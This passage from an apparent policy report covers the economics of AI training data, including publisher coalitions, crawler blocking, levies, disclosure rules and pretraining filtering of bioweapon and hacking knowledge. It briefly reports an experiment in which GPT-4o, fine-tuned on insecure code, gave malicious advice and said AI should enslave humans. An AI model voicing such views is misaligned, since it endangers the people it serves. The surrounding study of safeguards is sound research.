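Chhabria dismissed the idea that rulings against developers would stop the technology. He wrote that if books are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. Meta projected revenue of at least $460 billion from generative AI over ten years. But a developer that can afford to pay for books may still prefer to do without them. The Norwegian experiments and the openly licensed Comma model suggest that a developer could leave out most copyrighted books and lose fairly little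 general ability.

### Selling and refusing together

Publishers have started to organise. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. In October, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, the group announced more than 40 new members, including the New York Times, the Atlantic and the Economist.

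SPUR wants its members to agree on common standards for licensing deals. Standard terms should make contracts cheaper, which helps when high costs prevent a sale. But they don't stop members from undercutting each other, and several have already sold separately. The New York Times, for example, has licensed its content to Amazon, including for training, while it sues OpenAI.

A collecting society goes further by licensing many people's works in a single contract and dividing the income, as music societies have done for over a century. The Internet Licensing Collective, described in the previous section, applies a version of this to chatbot answers. A society can also pay for a lawsuit that no member could afford alone. In November 2025, the German music society GEMA won a ruling from a Munich court that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics its models had memorised.

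In the Nordic countries, the law lets a representative society license similar works by non-members too, unless they opt out. This largely solves the problem of tracking down individual authors. A compulsory licence would remove the right to refuse (see the section on rules). An American class action does something similar for past use. The *Bartz* settlement covered everyone who qualified and didn't opt out, whereas the *Kadrey* ruling bound only thirteen writers.

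Owners can also refuse together by blocking crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that, within about a year, websites had put about 5 percent of the tokens in C4, a widely used web corpus, off limits to AI crawlers, and 28 percent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Those restrictions rely on crawlers obeying robots.txt, but websites can also use software that detects and blocks AI crawlers. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. A default like this can block crawlers from thousands of sites without any agreement among their owners.

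Many crawlers get through anyway. Pachal cites a report by DataDome, which sells protection against bots, that scraping rose 185 percent in a year. He also describes companies that scrape websites and resell the text, a market worth about $1 billion by one estimate. A publisher that blocks OpenAI's crawler may therefore still have its articles taken by a reseller. Blocking can also reduce a publisher's traffic. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman estimate in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025) that large publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost 23 percent of their total traffic and 14 percent of their human visitors, compared with those that didn't.

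Blocking works better for a site with exclusive, frequently updated data behind a login, because a developer can't get the new material elsewhere or fall back on an old copy.

### The case against stronger owners

Competition law is the most immediate obstacle to joint bargaining. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), a group of lawyers in Washington had refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The US Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott, even though the lawyers had public-spirited reasons. Competing publishers would risk a similar ruling if they agreed to withhold their archives until developers paid more.

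Collecting societies are better able to hold out for a higher price, but only within limits. In 1979, the Supreme Court declined to treat the blanket licences of ASCAP and its rival BMI as automatically illegal. Member composers could still sell licences directly, so a buyer could bypass the society. A court order also limits ASCAP's ability to hold out by letting a judge set a reasonable fee when ASCAP and a buyer can't agree. A data society with the same rules could make licensing much cheaper, but it couldn't charge anything close to the full value of its members' work.

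Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, propose that AI agents could negotiate for individual creators. If it cost an agent only a few cents to negotiate a licence, even a $100 book would be worth buying. Jurcys and Fenwick warn that such agents could also collude. Without collusion, cheap bargaining would mainly make it easier for a developer to compare a thousand similar offers and take the lowest.

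Much of the extra money might not reach the people who wrote the text. Few of the deals in the previous section share revenue with creators, and a coalition of publishers has no obvious reason to change that. A society that pays by use would also tend to favour members with large archives and many readers. Authors can insist on a fixed share, as the journalists at Le Monde did, but they need bargaining power within the organisation as well as outside it.

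Higher prices would also affect developers unequally. A flat fee of $50 million is about half a percent of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter, but could exceed a university's budget for training a model. A fee based on revenue would be easier for a small company to pay, but would bring in little from developers who give their models away. But a small developer also has the most to gain from a single contract, because it can't afford a department to negotiate with hundreds of publishers.

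Crawler blocking puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A company that copied the web in 2023 still has those pages, while one that starts in 2026 finds many of the same sites closed to it. The newer company can use public archives such as Common Crawl, but those also miss new material when websites block their crawlers.

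## Can leaving out a small body of data keep a model from learning a dangerous skill?

A developer can keep a model from learning some rare facts by removing the texts that contain them, with little harm to the model's other abilities. Filtering is much less effective against a skill such as hacking, because a model can build most of that skill from ordinary programming knowledge. Even where filtering works, the effect lasts only until someone supplies the missing material.

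### Why rare knowledge is the best case

A model can usually do without any particular text because it can learn the same things from others. Specialised knowledge is harder to replace. Thousands of pages can illustrate how to end a polite letter, but a laboratory result may appear in only three papers, and a model may not be able to work it out by reasoning alone. Removing those papers should do little other damage, since Ruis and colleagues found that the documents behind one factual answer rarely help with another.

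A developer that wants to keep its model from learning a dangerous skill can delete every copy of the relevant data from its training set, whoever owns it, so nobody has to organise a boycott. The main difficulty is finding all the copies.

Suppose a harmful task requires five facts, and a model learns a fact if at least one copy stays in the corpus. If a filter misses copies at random, the chance that the model still learns all five facts is:

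| Copies of each fact | Filter catches 90% | Filter catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | Almost 0 |
| 20 | 52% | 0.02% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

Models often have to see a fact many times before they learn it, so a few missed copies probably matter less than this. Still, a filter has to be nearly perfect to remove a fact that appears in a hundred places, while a mediocre filter is good enough for a fact that appears once.

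Some of the earlier evidence is less encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues found that small models lost little accuracy when trained without the sentences that support certain facts. But these were ordinary facts, such as the names of capital cities, and the models got few of them right even when those sentences were included.

### Removing text about biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test on language models. It measured their knowledge of weapons-related biology with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions harmless enough to publish.

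They had a model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. Their strict filter then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in pretraining and 9.36 percent in the late phase. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the late phase and allowed almost half of them to stay. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total.

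O'Brien and colleagues removed eight percent of the corpus, which is not a small body of data. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, and a list of keywords also catches plenty of harmless biology, so the dangerous knowledge probably depended on far fewer documents.

They also had to fix the test, because a model could score 46 percent on the original questions by always choosing the longest answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version in which the model judges each answer separately. Their scores on general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension did not noticeably fall.

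The effect also lasted longer than other safeguards. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or try to disrupt what it has learned, but a few hundred steps of further training can undo either method. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related text, and further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back.

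Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the models' original training data, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is not much. They expect good training text to be harder to get than the compute, since building WMDP's questions and document collections cost over $200,000.

O'Brien and colleagues' models were well behind the best models of the same size, and multiple-choice questions test factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project. Filtering also seems less reliable against tendencies, such as toxic language, than against precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency without it.

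### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic tried something similar with text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained models on filtered and unfiltered datasets of equal size. Filtering lowered the score on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the margin over guessing fell by a third. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

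The unfiltered model had so little knowledge of the subject that filtering could not remove much, which makes the result hard to extend to a frontier model. The experiment does show how hard it is to find the documents to filter out. One classifier was the best of six at recognising harmful text in a set of invented examples. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that the invented examples differed too much from real documents.

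### Fragments in harmless documents

A filter that keeps or drops whole documents also misses fragments that could teach the skill in otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from a corpus of English pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this problem in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters after removing either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within each document from the training data.

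After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. After token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams but did only slightly worse in the neighbouring field of biology. Targeting tokens also worked better than dropping documents in the earlier toxicity experiment.

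Filtering out medical text had a stronger effect on larger models, because models trained on unfiltered data improved faster at medicine as they grew than filtered ones did. Small experiments may therefore understate how much a frontier model would lose without a subject's data. Quality filtering, by contrast, helps small models most. Rathi and Radford show that removing a subject's text can suppress a skill, but medicine is a huge field, so their result does not show that such text is necessarily a small share of the corpus.

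### Biological models without viral data

Some specialised models learn from protein or genome sequences instead of prose. The developers of two of them, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data as a precaution. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models did poorly on tasks involving those viruses.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran a more controlled test. They trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with several filters, the narrowest removing 0.11 percent of the entries and the broadest 4.8 percent. In a model with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the broadest by 0.161. The narrowest filter thus had almost two thirds of the broadest one's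 effect while removing about one fortieth as much data. The filtered models predicted other proteins about as well as models trained on unfiltered data.

That is a high degree of concentration, but further training on the excluded sequences, which are public, restored the lost performance at modest cost. The cost grew with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers and governments may also have to control access to the models or to the data. They also caution that their tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, not its ability to cause harm.

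### Why a hacking skill survives

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (its parameters) it planned to publish. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by removing related material from the training data. Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot did not want the release to extend what freely available models can do. The table shows results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

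| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The released model fails 19 percent of tasks, twice the 9.5 percent for the version without the cuts. But the uncut version scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and the cuts removed only a sixth of that gain.

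The timing of the cuts may explain part of this. The new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It therefore probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, and pretraining from scratch without the material might have lowered the score further.

The score probably wouldn't fall very far, though. To find a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and test its guesses. Programmers need the same abilities to fix ordinary bugs, and customers pay for models that have them. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot could hardly remove the data behind its Terminal-Bench result and still sell a coding model.

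If ten of a test's hundred tasks require obscure knowledge and the other ninety require only good programming, perfectly filtering that knowledge out of the training data lowers the score by at most ten points. Moonshot's result would fit such a test, but an imperfect filter could also explain it.

Leaving out the data also changes little if only one developer does it. Anyone who wants an open model with more hacking ability than Kimi K3.1 Pro can download DeepSeek's, unless other developers leave out the data too, voluntarily or because a rule requires it.

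### Grading data by hazard

Filtering lets each developer decide which data to leave out. Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting the most hazardous data before any developer gets it. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | Data, in outline | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with a record of use |
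| 2 | Data on certain traits of viruses that threaten animals | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Data on certain traits of viruses that threaten people | Approved uses only |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than natural viruses | Users who pass a screening |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computing system that holds the data, and a reviewer would check the results before releasing them. Models trained on the most hazardous data would also stay inside the system. OpenSAFELY, which gives researchers access to English health records, already works much like this, though nobody trains very large models in it.

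An independent board would write the rules, which would cover both private and publicly funded laboratories. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data. In a related article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) note that over 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent misuse of biological AI. The call followed a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic research.

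New laboratory data meets the four conditions from the first section better than any publisher's archive does. Few laboratories can produce it, replacing it requires expensive experiments, and its holders can restrict it before anyone else has a copy. The remaining condition, its value for learning a dangerous skill, is the least certain. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses that need testing.

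### The objections

Restrictions could slow research when it is most urgent. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes lifting them for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to recognise the outbreak first. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020. Companies used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the proposed system, a panel might have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exception would avoid the delay, but it would also open up the data when its misuse could do great harm.

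Universities also reward openness. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) raises this objection to a companion proposal from the nonprofit NTI, which would set access to biological AI tools according to four levels of risk. Promotion committees have only recently begun to value open software, and a laboratory that runs a controlled service would pay to maintain it for years and get little credit.

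A second problem is that much of the data is already public. Controls on new data can't undo that, as the quick recovery of the protein models shows. Their benefit depends on how much a model would learn from future experiments beyond what it can learn from existing data. That could be a lot. Bloomfield and colleagues expect measurements of what a virus does to matter more than its sequence alone, and such measurements are expensive to make.

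Filtering training data also doesn't prevent a model from using hazardous information it receives while someone is using it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions well when given the relevant passage, and a chatbot with web search can find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could have found the page too, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable for simple facts, but weaker for a model that can combine fifty papers its user couldn't follow. A company that controls access to its model could even take advantage of this by training the model without the hazardous knowledge and letting only trusted users connect it to a restricted library.

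The hardest objection to settle is that a capable model may infer what the filter removed. Chemistry and biology overlap with their dangerous applications, and Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly weakened the model in ordinary natural science. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels if models could learn dangerous skills from less sensitive data. So far, the protein experiments suggest that such inference is limited, because filtering mostly affected the groups of viruses whose data was missing. But those models had at most 3 billion parameters and were not built to reason through a problem, so the experiments don't show how many of the missing facts a frontier model could reconstruct by working through a chain of scientific arguments.

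## Which rules on training data could steer frontier AI development?

Rules on general training text could get creators paid and help them find out who used their work, but would do little to change what frontier models can do. Limits on the outputs of the strongest models are more promising, because only a few companies have those models. So are controls on some hazardous laboratory data, covered in the previous section. A government would have more influence over which models get built, when and by whom if it regulated chips rather than text.

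### Why chips are easier to control than text

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, trace this hold to four properties of compute:

- Detectability: a frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power, which is hard to hide.
- Excludability: whoever has the chips can cut off a user, and two users can't have the same computing power at the same time.
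- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Supply chain concentration: one company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only one other company, ASML, makes.

They rate compute high on all four. They rate data low on detectability and concentration and medium on the other two, mainly because a published file is very easy to copy. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

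But kinds of data differ, so the table rates four of them on the same criteria, using the evidence from earlier sections. The ratings in the top row come from Sastry and colleagues, and the others are rough judgements.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Web text | Low: a downloaded copy leaves no trace outside | Low: copies and archives remain | Medium: tokens are easy to count, quality is not | Low: millions of sites |
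| Licensed archives | Medium: contracts leave records | Medium: until the first copy leaks | Medium | Low in English, higher in small languages |
| Expert-made data | Medium: suppliers keep invoices | High until delivery | Low: one task may be worth fifty others | Medium: a few large firms, but easy to enter |
| Outputs of the strongest models | Medium: the provider logs every request | Medium: customers have to see the answers | Medium | High |

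Model outputs are the kind of training data most like compute, but customers can copy them, which they can't do with chips. Chips are also hard to replace. A new chip factory takes years to build, and ASML's chipmaking machines took decades to develop, whereas a developer that loses one source of web text can usually switch to another the same day.

### The case for starting with data

Rules based on compute usually apply to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. The threshold is 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and was 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that such thresholds miss dangerous models, because a small model trained on the right data can match a much larger one. In one of its examples, a test of outlining the object that a phrase describes, UniLSeg,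 a more specialised model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, compared with 73.4 for PaliGemma, a general model with 3 billion.

This is good evidence about narrow abilities, but it doesn't show that a small model can match a frontier model on all tasks. Sastry and colleagues also list specialised, low-compute models with dangerous abilities among the limits of their approach. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A compute threshold can cover the largest general models but would miss something like the protein models in the previous section. It can also miss fairly large general models such as Beam, whose pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold.

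Gupta and colleagues also cite gains in efficiency. In less than a year, researchers raised the best accuracy on an image test from 81.8 to 84.4 percent with 42 percent fewer operations. But the 42 percent refers to the operations a finished model needs to classify one image, so it is weak evidence about the cost of training.

The case for regulating training data is stronger for private records. A model is very unlikely to reveal someone's social security number if it has never seen it. Models also memorise unusual and duplicated items more readily than average ones, so a single record can matter even in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Existing laws cover personal information, classified documents and images of child abuse. Regulators could apply those laws to training sets without defining a "frontier" model.

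Small datasets can also change a model's behaviour after pretraining. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. The extra training took so little compute that regulators enforcing a rule based on chips would never have detected it.

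But restricting that dataset would not have helped much either, since anyone with a coding model can generate insecure code. The smaller and simpler a harmful dataset is, the easier it is to recreate. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data could undermine both compute-based and data-based rules.

Gupta and colleagues also assume that powerful models can't reason without memorising information, and that methods for shrinking a large dataset to a few examples are still far off. They say a rethink would be needed if these assumptions failed. The experiments with about a thousand worked solutions cast some doubt on the second assumption, although those solutions were effective only because the models had already been pretrained. Gupta and colleagues also note that a model can combine harmless facts into a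 sensitive one, which limits data rules in the same way as it limits filtering.

In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) accept that data is easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise, but still see it as a useful point of control. They propose measures for everyone who handles data, from producers and sellers to the developers who train on it. Singhal argues for using chip records and data records together. Chip records can show that someone trained a large model, but data records are needed to show what data went into it.

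### Making developers disclose what they used

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, providers list the main datasets and, for scraped text, the top 10% of web domains by volume. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. China requires training data to come from lawful sources.

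A summary helps an owner decide whether to sue or ask for a licence. It doesn't require the data to be concentrated, because even a small publisher benefits from finding its site on the list. But small publishers are the least likely to be listed. If a developer scraped a million domains, the list would name 100,000, and the owners of the other 900,000 wouldn't learn from it that their sites had been scraped. The summary also doesn't show which text mattered most to the model, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide which source to restrict.

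A case at the EU's top court shows why owners want more. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot in what Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) calls the first generative AI copyright case to reach that court. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the court's adviser considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He does presume that the chatbot used them to answer questions. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, but it illustrates that publishers can see their articles in a chatbot's answers but usually can't see them in its training data.

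A French bill would shift the burden of proof to AI developers. If a model's output or some other indication made it plausible that a developer had used an owner's work, a civil court would presume that it had unless the developer proved otherwise. Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026 and that the National Assembly scheduled it for 19 November. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, opposes it. La Lettre's *Google lobbies against making AI firms pay for cultural content* (2026) reports that Google planned to lobby members of parliament at an event in Paris a few days after the debate.

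The presumption would sometimes be wrong, because models learn facts and even wording from copies and other outlets. A developer could rebut it with complete records, but without them would lose cases it should have won. The bill would therefore give developers a strong reason to keep good records, whether or not it helped the owners.

### Letting owners refuse

EU law lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Szpunar thinks that training involves copying works but finds no unreasonable harm to their owners, which suggests that he would let the exception cover training.

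Britain's government proposed a similar exception in December 2024. Musicians and authors fought it, and the data law Parliament passed in 2025 only required the government to report on the question.

Few people are happy with how opt-outs work. In a text that The Living Library reproduces, Mensch calls the European system unworkable, partly because copies of works keep spreading online. In *The Battle for Data*, an economic study funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends opt-outs as a compromise but wants clear, standardised signals so that both sides know when a refusal counts.

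Better opt-out signals would strengthen consent, even for the owner of a single blog. Changing what a model can do requires the data to be far more concentrated, because the owners of nearly everything that teaches a given ability would have to opt out. Fan and colleagues' models lost little performance without the opted-out sites, so even a perfectly enforced opt-out would probably have its largest effect in specialised fields and small languages.

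That could hurt the countries that adopt it. Biga argues that restrictive rules stop a country from building models that handle its language and culture well. Meta has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Norwegian experiments lend it some support, at least for developers without a strong foreign model to start from.

### Licences and levies

Governments can also remove rights holders' right to refuse and require payment instead. Under a compulsory licence, a developer may use any covered work at a rate set by a third party. A levy is simpler because the developer pays a fixed share of its revenue regardless of which works it used.

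In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, owners could not opt out, and a single body would collect royalties and pass them on.

Europe is debating several possible rules on training data. The European Parliament called for new rules in March 2026, as Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reports. On 3 December, thirteen countries led by Germany asked the EU to revise its copyright law so that AI companies must pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026). None of the following proposals is law.

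Mensch proposed a levy on all commercial providers of AI models in Europe, with the money going to cultural industries, according to an AFP report in Columbia Gorge News. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* gives the rate as 1 to 1.5 percent of revenue. In return, developers would get protection from liability for training on material they can access on the web. The magazine likens the plan to a compulsory purchase order.

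Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) works out a similar idea in more detail. This European think tank consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, among others. Its mechanism has four main steps:

1. A company that sells access to a model in the EU pays a percentage of its EU revenue from that access, wherever it trained the model.
2. Owners of publicly available content can no longer opt out of training. Content behind a paywall stays outside the scheme, so its owner can still refuse or sell a licence.
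3. Most of the money goes to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers.
4. A fixed share goes to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

The guaranteed share is meant to prevent publishers and labels from keeping all the licence fees, the problem in the Amsterdam paper that Rijo describes. The paywall rule preserves bargaining power only for owners who can keep developers out. It could also encourage more publishers to restrict access to their sites, which would leave human readers with less to read.

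Germany would instead charge for AI output that competes directly with human work. *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) reports that owners who allow unrestricted training on their work would receive collective royalties, while those who opt out would negotiate their own licences. The money would go to people whose income suffers, whether or not their work improved the model, which is similar to Judge Chhabria's focus on market harm. But the German paper leaves open how to calculate the fee and what counts as direct competition.

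A levy doesn't require the value of training data to be concentrated, because the developer owes the same amount whether ten publishers or ten million people supplied all the value. Concentration matters only when a collecting society divides the money. Attribution scores are too unreliable to set the shares, so the society would have to use a rougher measure, such as sales or readership.

### What a levy would cost a frontier developer

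The cost depends on revenue, and current figures are hard to find. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* estimates annualised revenue of $20 billion for OpenAI in 2025 and $14 billion for Anthropic in February 2026. Both have probably grown a lot since, given what Anthropic now spends on compute. For a rough estimate, suppose that

- a developer earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, so the levy applies to $10 billion
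- it spends $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, about four times what Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026
- its largest pretraining run takes 5 × 10^26 operations, at 10^18 operations per chip-hour and $2 an hour, which comes to $1 billion

The 15 percent rate in the table is the low end of Mather Economics' estimate of the share of AI revenue that publishers could earn. The last column assumes that the developer pays the whole levy by buying less compute, and that training compute would otherwise grow fourfold each year.

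| Levy on EU revenue | Cost per year | Compared with the largest run | Share of compute spending | Resulting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | 10% | 0.25% | Under a day |
| 1.5% | $150 million | 15% | 0.4% | 1 day |
| 15% | $1.5 billion | 150% | 3.75% | 10 days |

So even a levy ten times as high as Mensch's would delay the developer's progress in compute by only about ten days. The delay would probably be shorter, because the developer could raise its prices or accept a lower profit. The delay is also proportional to the EU's share of the developer's sales. If that share were half, a 1.5 percent levy would cost $375 million and cause a delay of two and a half days.

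A levy can be cheap for developers and still disappoint the creators it is supposed to pay. At Sacra's older revenue figures and the same 20 percent share, a levy of 1.5 percent would raise $102 million a year from OpenAI and Anthropic together. That is only about twice what OpenAI pays News Corp, and it would have to be shared among all the creators in the scheme.

A levy on revenue also gives a developer no reason to choose different data or train a safer model. A government could vary the rate, for example by charging less for models that pass an outside audit, but then the audit's criteria, rather than the levy, would steer development.

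### Records that an auditor can check

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that developers and data vendors report their datasets to auditors. These reports could contain far more than a public summary, because competitors would not see them. Singhal points out that any enforcement of existing disclosure rules depends on the developer's own account. Outsiders can check such an account in at least three ways.

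A publisher can plant a canary token, a unique random string such as a 20-digit number, in its pages. A model that wasn't trained on the number has a one in 10^20 chance of producing it by luck, so a model that reproduces it almost certainly trained on some copy of the page. Failure to reproduce the number is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on the page, because the model may not have memorised it or the developer may have filtered it out. Using a model to rewrite the page as a list of questions and answers would also probably remove the number but keep the facts.

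Dataset inference is a statistical test of whether a developer trained on a whole collection. The auditor compares how well the model predicts texts from the collection with how well it predicts similar texts that can't have been in its training data. The test suits an owner with thousands of documents better than an author with one. Singhal cautions that neither method proves compliance.

Chip records offer a third check. Suppose a developer declares the same number of parameters and tokens as Reflection did for Beam. Training at that size requires 3.3 × 10^24 operations, but the developer's chips performed 5 × 10^24. The extra operations are enough to train the model on another 12 trillion tokens. There might be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs, but an auditor would know to ask. This check would miss a small dataset, since a billion tokens of hazardous text would account for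 only 0.004 percent of the declared training.

Audits therefore work well for large bodies of text and for records with a distinctive mark. They require few enough developers for an authority to inspect them all, which is the case at the frontier, but they don't require the value of training data to be concentrated.

Hausenloy and colleagues also want data vendors to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. This would work best if a few suppliers sold most of the valuable material, which is only partly true of expert-made tasks. Identity checks could still help with a narrow category of tasks that few experts are qualified to write, such as those that teach a model to handle dangerous viruses.

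### Limits on who can learn from the strongest models

A company that sells access to a model can verify its customers, cap their use, look for suspicious patterns and hide the model's reasoning. As of December 2026, the company's legal protection still comes mainly from its terms of service. A government could require such checks or make it an offence to evade them.

Providers may struggle to detect customers who are generating training data, because useful training sets can be tiny. If each of LIMO's 817 solutions were 10,000 tokens long, the whole set would be about 8 million tokens. At $15 per million tokens, it would cost roughly $120, and no provider could tell the buyer from an ordinary customer. A set of 1.2 million solutions of the same length, like the one behind OpenThinker3, would be 12 billion tokens and cost $180,000. A provider would notice that on one account, but perhaps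 not on a thousand accounts with 12 million tokens each.

Limits on use are more likely to slow large-scale copying than to stop it. Hiding the model's reasoning may help more, because it makes each answer less useful for training, but it also makes it harder for honest customers to check the model's work.

Restricting access to model outputs works only if every company with a model of a given strength does it, so it depends on development being highly concentrated. Once someone publishes an equally strong open model, a rival can train on that model's outputs instead, and the restrictions protect only the abilities that the open model lacks.

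### Adding data instead of restricting it

A government can also pay for data that developers lack. Open Future (2025) describes a paradox in which the open web supplies most of what models learn from, yet access to restricted data still gives a developer an advantage. If a few owners hold valuable data, a public dataset that covers the same ground weakens their position and helps developers who can't afford a licence. If the value is already spread across many websites, another public dataset makes little difference.

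Proposals of this kind predate most of the lawsuits. In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth (2023) suggested standard disclosures, audits funded jointly by the industry, and a requirement that developers contribute high-quality data to a shared pool. They worried that people would stop writing for public sites once chatbots answered their questions. The share of Open Future's levy for libraries and open knowledge projects serves a similar purpose.

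Public data can modestly steer development. Developers use data that is cheap and good, so a large licensed collection of Norwegian prose or medical guidelines would probably improve their models in those areas. But the sponsor of a public dataset can't keep it from a foreign rival or a reckless developer.

### Competition and developers abroad

Which copying rules apply depends on where the copying happens. A developer may be able to train in a permissive country and sell the finished model elsewhere, which gives governments a reason to relax their laws. This argument is under way in Australia, for example, where the head of IFPI, the record companies' association, warned against loosening copyright to accommodate AI training and investment (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Global music industry body warns Australia against weakening AI copyright law*).

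A levy on sales avoids most of this, because a company owes the same on a euro of European revenue wherever it trained its model. It can still affect companies differently. If Mistral made 80 percent of its sales in the EU, a levy of 1.5 percent would take 1.2 percent of its total revenue, compared with 0.3 percent for an American company that made 20 percent of its sales there. Mensch supports the idea anyway, presumably because legal certainty is worth more to a small company that can't afford years of lawsuits. (By Sacra's estimate, Mistral's annualised revenue was $400 million in January 2026, so the levy would cost it about $5 million.)

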